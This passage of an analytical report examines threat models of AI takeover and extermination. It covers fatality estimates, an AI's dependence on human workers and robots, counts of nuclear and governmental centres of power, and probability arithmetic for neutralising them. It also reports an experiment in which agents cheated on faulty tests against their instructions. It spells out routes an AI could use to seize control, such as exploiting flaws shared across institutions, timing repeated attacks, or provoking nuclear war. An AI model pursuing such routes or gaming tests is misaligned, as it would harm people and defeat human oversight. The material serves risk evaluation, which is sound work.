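| The AI wants people dead, or changed in ways as bad as death | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and killing to keep power | No figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The estimates for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

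Industrial expansion is the largest cause, since it could kill people as a by-product, as in the earlier example of an AI whose factories overheat the planet. Greenblatt thinks that even very slight concern for people would often prevent this, because protecting them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. One critic replied that a billionth of those resources might still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI that cared only slightly about people might prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt later became a little more pessimistic. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%.

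On these numbers, at least three fifths of the risk of extinction comes after the AI has taken control. That fits the Observatory's picture, in which control comes first and death later, but much of that risk isn't extermination. Greenblatt counts people as extinct if everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, whether or not the AI meant to kill them. His definition of death also includes altering someone's mind so drastically, without consent, that the person effectively no longer exists. So the 25% isn't the chance that an AI would set out to kill everyone, and it's an even worse guide to how capable the AI would have to be.

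Levin, replying to Greenblatt, estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% seems to come from the first two outcomes alone. If the second kills half of all people on average, expected deaths are (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. That calculation would leave out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If even 10 percentage points of the 63% were such takeovers, the figure would fall to about 70%. Levin's high estimate therefore depends on the disputed assumption that an AI can hardly ever take control without mass killing.

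### Would weaker AIs kill more people?

Greenblatt also suggests that a less powerful AI might kill a larger share of humanity, because it would be less sure of winning while people were alive to resist, whereas an AI with overwhelming power could ignore them. Someone in the discussion went further and called killing people to make takeover easier by far the most likely route to extinction. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and once it had enough robots, an early mass killing would make every later step simpler.

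In reply, Greenblatt pointed out that the killing in AI 2027 hardly affected the AI's chance of winning. Killing people earlier would have made the result less predictable and might have provoked a stronger response, while the AI could gain power quietly by waiting. He added that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. His critics answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI might not. That difference is real, but it removes only one reason for restraint. Coup leaders also avoid massacres because killing makes enemies of people who might otherwise not have resisted, and an AI that hasn't yet won has the same reason for caution.

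Greenblatt also asked about the "marginal returns to death", meaning how much each further killing improves the AI's chances of taking control. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance if it kills nobody, 75% if it kills 30% of humanity and 77% if it kills 90% (these numbers are invented). It has a strong reason to kill the first 30% and very little reason to kill more. Killing the last fraction of humanity would add almost nothing, because people in remote villages are the least able to threaten it. Greenblatt's argument is therefore a much better explanation of why a weaker AI might kill many people than of why it would kill everyone.

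A weaker AI is also less able to kill. The claim requires AIs that are strong enough to cause death on a huge scale but too weak to take control without doing so. Such AIs may well be possible, since a single weapon could kill millions without giving its owner a government or an army. But an AI that weak would probably still need people to run its power stations, repair its machines and take its side. It would have more reason to fear humanity than a stronger AI would, but it would also lose more by killing the people it depends on.

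The number of people an AI would kill may not rise steadily with its capability. A model could become able to kill hundreds of millions in a failed or partly successful attempt to take power before it could either exterminate humanity or control it. An evaluator who tests only for those last two abilities would miss this danger.

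## Check whether the AI could survive without human workers

An AI that killed everyone today would probably stop working soon afterwards, because people operate and repair the chips, data centres and power systems it depends on. A post on the AI Impacts blog therefore describes killing all humans as suicide for the AI.

Electricity would probably fail first. Some dams and solar farms might run unattended for a while, but nobody would deliver fuel or replace a burnt-out transformer. The graphics processors that run AI would last longer, about five to seven years according to AI Impacts. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge needed exists only in engineers' heads. They pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

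An AI could try to learn all this in advance, but it would have to test its skills before relying on them to survive. The post argues that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid far more easily than an AI lying about its aims. This is a good argument about an AI working in secret, but it is weaker if chip companies want AI to run their factories, because the test would then look like ordinary business.

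A commenter complained that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. Stockpiling might be one. If an AI had nine spare chips for every chip in use, and stored chips didn't deteriorate, it could keep computing for about sixty years instead of six. So on the day of the attack, the AI might need only enough robots, parts and power to keep going until it had built the rest of a complete industry. That is a lower requirement, but still far beyond anything an AI controls now.

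### What a self-sufficient AI would have to run

One of the four capabilities RAND listed is the ability to keep going without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described what this would involve in more detail in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defined a completely self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure that, if every human suddenly died, they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

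Just to keep running, these AIs would need robots to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. They could at first run more copies on the same chips by improving their software. Once those improvements ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct new buildings and power plants. Over the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms and their own pollution.

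The chain is a loop, because the robots that repair the power plants also need chips and power. One missing part that only people know how to make could eventually stop everything.

Machines are nowhere near closing this loop. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would cut its output to zero. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but its combine harvesters would sit idle without people. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines alone could first produce anything at all in a sector. She thinks AI research may be close to that point or even past it, and expects the production of AI, which includes mines, factories and power plants, to reach it later.

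Self-sufficiency depends on how people deploy AI as well as on what a model can do. An AI might be able to run every power station through robots, but if people still run them, it can't yet survive without those people. An evaluator who tests a model in a laboratory could therefore learn whether it has the necessary skills without learning whether it has the necessary machines.

### Ten years or fifty

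Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. She debated this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics and self-driving cars. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is their brains. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly, and the main limit would be how many robots factories can build. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype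 robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

Lee's favourite evidence is the slow spread of delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he reported on small wheeled robots, made by the company Starship, that delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. Lee expects humanoid robots to spread slowly too, with 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and the 100 million or one billion cheap, repairable robots that would replace human labour.

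The example shows how slowly a working machine can spread when it makes little money. Robots that could help build and staff chip factories, by contrast, would be enormously profitable, because, as Cotra says, AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but doubts that the need for routine human labour is what limits expansion. He suspects that most routine factory work is already automated, and that expansion is slow because it depends on a few experts whose knowledge is hard to write down.

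He illustrates this by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is valuable, or AI could become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first reply works best for the most profitable steps. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of more ordinary components further up the supply chain, which nobody has much incentive to automate one by one. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do those jobs, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots arriving.

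Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots there are and what they can do. Cotra would also track the quality of robotic hands and how much of the work in chip factories and power plants still needs people. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair, and regards humanoids as the warning sign. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. If robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, he would conclude that people are still essential.

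### The robots of 2026

By that test, robot shipments in 2026 count against Lee's view. Fortune (2026) puts humanoid shipments in 2025 at just over 13,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 by the end of the year. In December, Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported that Counterpoint's total for the year so far had passed 38,000. Other counts differ widely. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for the first half from Chinese makers alone, while another research firm found 19,100 worldwide.

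If makers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and then doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million, the bottom of Lee's range, in 2036, at about the end of Cotra's ten years. Industry forecasters expect slower growth. IDC (2026) predicts 510,000 shipments by 2030, compared with the 800,000 that annual doubling would give.

But most of these robots don't do the kind of work an AI would need to survive. IDC found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). One robot from AgiBot, the largest maker, demonstrates a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai, but that is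 little evidence that it could repair a substation.

The evidence on quality favours Lee. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), summarising an article in The Economist, reports that poor reliability, limited durability and high cost still prevent humanoids from replacing workers on a large scale. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that people still outpace humanoids in car factories. Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) warns against judging robots by their videos, which might show the one success in a hundred attempts. Even AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September, said that long-term maintenance was an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

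Maintenance matters more as the number of robots grows. A thousand robots that each break down once a week need 52,000 repairs a year, which an AI could perhaps manage. Ten million such robots need 520 million repairs a year, and if other robots do the repairs, those break down too. So shipment figures alone can't show how close AI is to self-sufficiency. They would be much more useful with data on how long the robots last, which makers rarely publish.

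### When Sable stops needing people

The most famous recent story of AI killing everyone, in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accounts for the AI's need for workers. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine an AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. The table follows the plot as told in SuperSummary's study guide to the book and adds what killing everyone would mean for Sable at each stage.

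| Stage | Does Sable need people? | If it killed everyone then |
|---|---|---|
| Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 processors | Yes, for everything | Sable would stop too |
| It steals a copy of itself and runs it in secret on 2,000 processors | Yes, for power and chips; it also pays and befriends people who act for it | Sable would stop too |
| It causes a pandemic that kills 10% of people within six months | Yes, to keep its infrastructure running | Sable would lose the workers it had chosen to save |
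| Factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead | Less and less | The risk to Sable would shrink as robots took over |
| Three years after leaving the laboratory, it becomes superintelligent and invents self-replicating molecular factories | No | Sable would lose nothing it needed |

Sable has a particular reason to look after its hardware. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book with page numbers, says that Sable "performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel". If its data centres failed, Sable would have fewer copies running and would be less intelligent when it needed to work out how to repair them.

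The pandemic works more like a seizure of power than an attempt at extermination. Sable picks an attack that lets it choose whom to save, so that it can weaken people's control without destroying the infrastructure it depends on. Survivors need treatments that only Sable's copies can design quickly, so they devote every available processor to running those copies. The deaths also leave so many jobs empty that resistance to automation disappears. At this point about 820 million people are dead and humanity has lost much of its ability to resist, but more than seven billion people are still alive. Sable can't do without them until years later.

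So in the book, an AI needs more to kill everyone than to take control. Yudkowsky had described a similar sequence in an earlier question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless. According to the *Transcript*, he expected an AI to start by getting humans to do things for it, because that would probably be fastest, and then to seek machinery of its own, because people are "glacially slow".

This is only one fictional plot, however. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Part II* says that it "isn't a prediction" and that many different paths could lead to the same end. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the story is set in the near future mainly because that was easier to write. It also mentions an alternative with no sudden breakthrough, in which AI spreads gradually through the economy until AIs acting together could cut people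 out. In that version, people have already built much of what the AI would need to live without them, so there might be hardly any gap between being able to take control and being able to kill everyone.

The story's last step is its most doubtful. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) notes that Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and that nobody suspects an AI even during a plague that lasts for years. He adds that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories might be very hard, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. If Sable failed to invent them, it would still control the survivors, but it would need them until it had enough ordinary robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes this slower route, in which an AI takes over a country and builds robotic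 infrastructure before it attacks everyone else.

Cotra can imagine a shortcut in which superintelligent systems direct people and robots in laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she thinks it is hard to show that the probability is very low. Lee thinks such machines might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. If Cotra is right, counting humanoid robots could give too little warning.

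### What it takes to keep the workers

An AI that disempowers people without killing them can rely on them to run its power stations. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Lee thinks it will become technically possible for an AI to run a whole society through workers who wear cameras and follow instructions given through earpieces. He expects this at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. If he is right, an AI might be able to disempower humanity long before it could exterminate everyone and still keep the industry it needs running.

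But Lee doubts that people would tolerate the earpieces, and the AI would have to do more than give instructions. Workers would need food, medicine and a reason to turn up, and someone would have to train their replacements. The AI would also have to notice when a crew was deliberately working slowly or an engineer had secretly disabled a safety system, and it would have to keep supervising people for as long as it needed them. These tasks require judgement about people, while repairing a turbine through a robot requires dexterity and a feel for materials, so an AI could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

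Today's AI systems seem closer to managing people than to replacing them physically, since, as Newman observes, nearly all the visible progress in AI has been in work that happens inside a computer. An AI might not even have to set up a system to keep people working. Power-station staff already work for wages without asking who uses the electricity. If an AI gained control quietly, through companies that kept paying their staff, farmers would keep feeding everyone as before. AI Impacts objects that getting all the necessary workers around the world to cooperate would be much harder than persuading a small, selected group. That objection is strongest after a violent takeover, when the workers would know whom they were serving and the shops might be empty.

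The AI wouldn't need everyone. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI. Twenty million would be one person in 410. Even if each of them needed ten others to provide food, housing, care and training, the total would be 220 million, and the AI could in principle do without about 97% of humanity. In practice it would be hard to pick out the right 3%. As Lee says, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be at that mine. An AI that killed people indiscriminately would kill workers before discovering that it needed them. Its dependence on labour therefore gives it a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a much weaker reason not to kill a great many people.

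Cotra would like someone to map the whole process of producing AI and track how many people it still needs. Human resistance could become much less effective long before that number reached zero. While AI depends on tens of millions of workers, a widespread refusal to work could stop it. If it needed only a thousand people, with no special training, it would have to find or coerce just one person in 8.2 million, and it could replace anyone who refused. A strike probably wouldn't stop such an AI, though it would still destroy itself if it killed everyone.

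## Count the independent centres of human power

How hard it would be for an AI to disempower humanity while leaving most people alive depends on how many opponents could stop it and whether one attack could disable several of them at once. A centre of power is a human organisation that can mount serious resistance by its own decision. A regional army command, for example, counts as a separate centre only if it would keep fighting after its government surrendered.

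### What counts as serious resistance

The number of independent centres of human power ranges from nine to about two hundred, depending on what a body must be able to do to count as one. Only the nine and the number of governments are firm figures.

| What the body must be able to do | Who qualifies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Use nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed states | 9 |
| Fight a long conventional war | The nuclear states and other large militaries | Perhaps a few dozen |
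| Turn a country's police, industry and volunteers against the AI | Governments | 193 members of the United Nations |
| Switch off the AI's computers or stop supplying them | Large computing, chip and AI firms | Perhaps a few dozen |

Military budgets don't provide a clear cutoff for which countries to count. According to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), the world spent $2.9 trillion on its armed forces in 2025. The United States spent $954 billion, and India, in fifth place, spent $92.1 billion, less than a tenth as much. Yet even countries without nuclear weapons can do a lot of damage. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that Ukrainian drone attacks in 2025 helped to reduce Russia's fleet of nuclear-capable strategic bombers from about 67 to about 60.

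The firms matter most while the AI is weak. A company can stop an AI that runs only in its own data centres without needing an army. But firms aren't fully independent of governments, which can order them to shut a system down, so adding the two groups together counts some resistance twice.

The count also depends on the AI. If all its hardware is in one country, it could lose everything to that country's government, to the firm that owns the machines or even to an electricity company. A self-sufficient AI with factories on several continents could survive any of those losses. So the number of human institutions that could seriously resist falls as the AI's physical resources grow, even if none of those institutions gets weaker.

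It is harder to decide whether guerrilla groups count as centres of power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States had unquestionable technological dominance over Vietnam and the Taliban, and lost to both. If every determined armed group counts, there could be thousands of centres, and an AI would need a reach closer to what extermination requires. But those groups outlasted an opponent that could go home and wanted to decide how their countries were governed. An AI might not care who governs a region as long as the fighters there can't reach its machines.

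### The nine arsenals

Nuclear-armed states are the easiest centres to count and probably among the hardest to neutralise. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest are in storage.

| State | Usable warheads | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
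| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9,745** | **4,012** |

Even for nuclear weapons, the count depends on the definition. Nine states own them, but only six can retaliate without first taking warheads out of storage, and the figures for China and India are very uncertain. Countries that only host another state's weapons don't add to the total. Several European states have American bombs on their soil, for example, but the United States keeps custody of them.

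The nine are not completely separate either. Kristensen and Korda note that British submarines carry missiles from a pool shared with the United States. In July 2025 Britain and France formally agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and their plans may extend to aligning submarine patrols. Each country still decides for itself whether to fire, so they remain separate centres, but a fault in something they share could affect more than one of them.

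### Why an arsenal can outlast its capital

Nuclear states design their forces for second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If an enemy could destroy a country's weapons by striking first, those weapons would not deter an attack. States therefore spread out and hide their forces, and build several separate ways to send orders.

Submarines are the best-known example. Britain keeps at least one on patrol at all times. Winter-Levy writes that they are hard to find because the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar and most other means of detection, and the boats are extremely quiet. An attacker would also have to find all of them at the same moment. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous.

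These forces may not need living leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. An AI therefore couldn't disarm such a state just by capturing its ruler, as the Spanish captured the Aztec and Inca emperors.

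However, states built these protections against other states, and a force that can survive an attack may still be unable to resist an AI. A submarine commander opens the letter after concluding that Britain has been destroyed, and might never open it if an AI had gained control quietly and the country looked normal. If the AI ran in data centres all over the world, including in Britain, the commander also might not know where to aim, and any strike could kill the people the weapons were supposed to protect.

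The threat of retaliation might also have less effect on an AI. Winter-Levy says that even if 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal were destroyed, the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The loss of cities wouldn't matter to an AI in itself, but it would still need its power stations and chip factories. How much retaliation would deter it depends on how concentrated those are and how quickly it could replace them.

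### Does AI make the hidden forces easier to find?

Most of the specialists quoted here think submarines will stay hidden. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found that the only real improvement was a gradual one in using AI to analyse the sounds that underwater microphones pick up. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects them to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

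David Stupples, an engineering professor, disagrees and writes that the ocean is "becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". This may be true of some waters without threatening second-strike capability, because detecting submarines more often is much easier than finding all of them at once.

An argument about cost is harder to dismiss. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a lead in AI might then build enough to make a disarming strike realistic, while its rivals struggled to build countermeasures. Winter-Levy replies that rivals would see construction on that scale and have time to respond. He is more worried about sudden progress in analysing data that states already collect, because outsiders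 might not notice it. Both arguments depend on whether AI improves faster than the threatened states adapt, which studies of today's sensors can't show.

Winter-Levy calls cyber operations the biggest uncertainty for the systems that carry nuclear orders. States protect these networks heavily and keep backups that work in different ways. An attacker can't rehearse on the real networks without risking discovery, so even a very capable AI might not be able to estimate its chance of success.

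All of these assessments concern one state using AI against another, but a misaligned AI might already be operating inside several states' systems. Kristensen and Korda report that, as far as outsiders can tell, AI in nuclear command mainly does support work such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators, and doesn't have launch authority. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is being integrated before the safeguards are ready.

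Horowitz (2026) argues that states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways when they are confident in their second strike. A government that wrongly believed its submarines had become detectable might therefore hand more of its nuclear system to AI, and do so sooner, creating a new weakness even though the submarines were still hidden.

### The chance of neutralising every centre

Suppose an AI neutralises each centre with probability p, and success against one has no bearing on success against another. Its chance of neutralising all n centres is then

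P = pⁿ

The table shows how quickly this falls as the number of centres rises. The probabilities for a single centre are invented.

| Chance against each centre | All 9 | All 50 | All 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 8% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 91% | 61% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An AI that is 95% likely to succeed against any given centre will probably neutralise all nine nuclear states, but will almost certainly fail against at least one of fifty centres. To have a 90% chance of neutralising them all, it would need a 98.8% chance against each of nine centres, or 99.8% against each of fifty. Two evaluators who define serious resistance differently, so that one counts nine centres and the other fifty, could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

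The formula assumes that the centres are independent, but modern institutions rarely are. They buy the same chips, run the same software and increasingly use the same AI models. If fifty centres relied on five suppliers, and each supplier's customers either all resisted an AI or all failed to, the AI would face only five independent obstacles. With a 95% chance of success against each supplier's group, it would succeed against all fifty centres 77% of the time, compared with 8% if every centre were independent.

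Partial dependence can matter just as much. Imagine a flaw common to every centre that has a 90% chance of bringing them all down. If it doesn't work, the AI has a 50% chance against each centre separately. Its overall chance against any one centre is still 95%, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But its chance of neutralising all fifty is now about 90%. To find the effective number of independent centres, we can ask how many would give the same result under the simple formula:

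effective number = ln(0.90) / ln(0.95) ≈ 2

So fifty centres that share this flaw offer about as much protection as two that are fully independent. Adding fifty more with the same flaw would hardly help, but adding one without it could help a lot.

Dependence can also lower the AI's chances, since an attack on one centre warns the rest. If the AI has a 95% chance against the first of nine centres but only 80% against each of the others once they are alerted, its chance of neutralising all nine falls to 16%. It could avoid this by acting everywhere at once or going unnoticed, but both require more capability.

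The AI might not have to neutralise every centre itself. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) asks whether an AI could deliberately set off or worsen a conflict between two nuclear states. This is an old problem in nuclear strategy, but most earlier work considered a smaller country or a terrorist group as the third party. If an AI could do this, the centres might weaken one another, and the arithmetic above would overstate the AI's task. But a nuclear war would be a very poor route to control for an AI that wasn't yet self-sufficient.

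### Would rival AIs protect people?

Governments and firms will have AIs of their own, so if one company's AI tried to seize power, other AIs could help to stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs had aims different from humanity's and were willing to coordinate. People would then be facing all the AIs together, and the outcome would depend much more on the AIs' combined numbers and resources, compared with humanity's, than on how many separate organisations owned them.

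In the formula, the AIs that defend the centres would become the flaw the centres share. The argument holds if the AIs coordinate. Karnofsky assumes that they do in order to ask what would follow, and doesn't try to establish it there.

There are good reasons to doubt that AIs would conspire with each other against humans. Two AIs can both have aims their developers didn't intend without having the same aims. They would need to communicate in a way people couldn't monitor, and each would need some assurance that the other would keep their agreement once humans were no longer in power. Either might do better by exposing the plot and earning its owners' trust.

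A plot is harder to keep secret when more AIs are involved. If fifty AIs each had an independent 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them kept it would be only 8%. But copies of a single model would probably make similar choices, so fifty copies might be little more likely to betray the plot than one. A balance of power therefore depends more on how many different models there are than on how many organisations use them.

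Recent experiments show how alike such copies can be. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected.

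When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

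The agents copied each other rather than planning together. Each was trying to pass its own test, and none had to keep a secret, trust a partner or wait for a signal. They cheated in a record that everyone could read. A takeover would require AIs to share a long-term aim and hide it, and these experiments didn't test whether they could. But the results suggest that AIs guarding separate institutions might go wrong together without conspiring, because each copied the others.

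The agents did not all behave alike. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Every agent in the networks was a copy of a single OpenAI model, so the study gives little evidence about how cheating would spread among a mixture of models. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. These results give institutions that rely on AI a reason to use models from different developers and to make sure that a warning from any one model reaches people early.

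### Institutions are fewer than people

An AI attempting extermination has to reach 8.2 billion people, rather than nine nuclear arsenals or 193 governments, because disabling a government doesn't kill its citizens.

Extermination would also take correspondingly more physical effort. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) judged in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, given their cost and the number that could be produced. Their threshold for a catastrophe was one million deaths across several regions, and killing everyone would mean 8,200 times as many deaths.

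The formula for centres also applies to isolated groups of survivors. Suppose there were a thousand such groups, each large enough to recover. If the outcomes were independent, a 99% chance of killing each group would give the AI only a 0.004% chance of killing them all. To match its 63% chance against nine nuclear states, it would need about a 99.95% chance of killing each group. Shared weaknesses would help the AI here too. Remote communities may not share software or suppliers, but they all breathe the same air and depend on the same climate.

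Disempowerment therefore requires fewer targets than extermination, but the count overstates how much easier that makes it, because a nuclear state has spent decades preparing for an attack and is far harder to neutralise than a village. An exterminating AI would still have to overcome many of the centres of power as well as find the villages, unless it acted too fast or too secretly for those centres to interfere.

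## Compare disabling chosen capacities with killing indiscriminately

An AI could neutralise a government or an army without destroying it, by disabling the capacities that organised resistance depends on and leaving the people alone.

| Capacity | What people need it for | How they might restore or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Learning what is happening and agreeing on a response | Older equipment, messengers, whatever networks still work |
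| Command | Giving orders that others will follow | Deputies, standing orders, local leaders |
| Weapons | Destroying the AI's machines and defending their own | Stockpiles, allies, new production |
| Industry | Supplying power, food, fuel and spare parts | Repairs, imports, rationing |
| Building or switching off AI | Stopping the AI or setting other AIs against it | Other firms' computers, models and staff |

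People don't always need all five capacities to stop an AI. Which ones matter depends on how self-sufficient and spread out the AI is, as does the number of centres of power. A technician might be able to stop an AI that runs in one building, while weapons and industry matter more against one that runs at many sites.

### What each approach demands

To disable only chosen capacities, an AI has to know which systems its opponents rely on, what those systems depend on and what people would use instead. It then has to find out whether the attack worked, which may be hard because an army that stops transmitting may have lost its radios or just turned them off. An AI that isn't self-sufficient also has to spare the power stations and workers it needs, since a blackout that silenced an army could shut down the AI too.

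Gathering and analysing information is work that AI may do well, and an AI that already runs a system for its owners knows a good deal about it. But the attack is only the start, because people repair things. If repairs take R days and the system then works for W days before the next attack, the share of time it is out of action is

R / (R + W)

If each repair takes four days, an attacker who wanted to keep a site out of action 90% of the time would have to hit it again within about 11 hours of every repair, or roughly 82 times a year. A hundred such sites would require about 8,200 attacks a year.

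Killing indiscriminately requires much less information about the victims than disabling chosen capacities does, and deaths can't be reversed. Its main difficulty is that the AI would have to reach almost everyone.

### A faulty update and a blackout

Two recent accidents show how much one fault can disable. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule took 21 inputs, but the program applying the rules supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so neither the company's tests nor the first few releases exposed the mismatch. The first rule that needed the missing value made the program read memory beyond the end of its data, which crashed the computers.

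CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, which was under 1% of all Windows machines according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* (2024). About 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again within a week, and about 99% by 29 July.

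*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals checked, or 34%. The fault affected fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines, but it disrupted this many hospitals, probably because so many large organisations used the same supplier. Of the affected services, 58% recovered within six hours, while 8% were out for more than two days.

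The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, where about 55 million people live. An expert panel found that many factors had combined to cause it, in a report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators. Voltage rose too quickly for the available controls, and generators disconnected. That pushed the voltage higher, so more generators disconnected. Automatic defences activated but couldn't stop a failure caused by excess voltage. According to Digital Substation, both countries lost all their load in a cascade that took about 90 seconds.

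The failure hardly spread beyond the peninsula. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) mentions only a very brief outage in a small area of southern France. Some early attempts to restart the grid failed, but Power Peak Digest reports that operators had restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22 the next morning, after about 12 hours, and Spain's by 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours.

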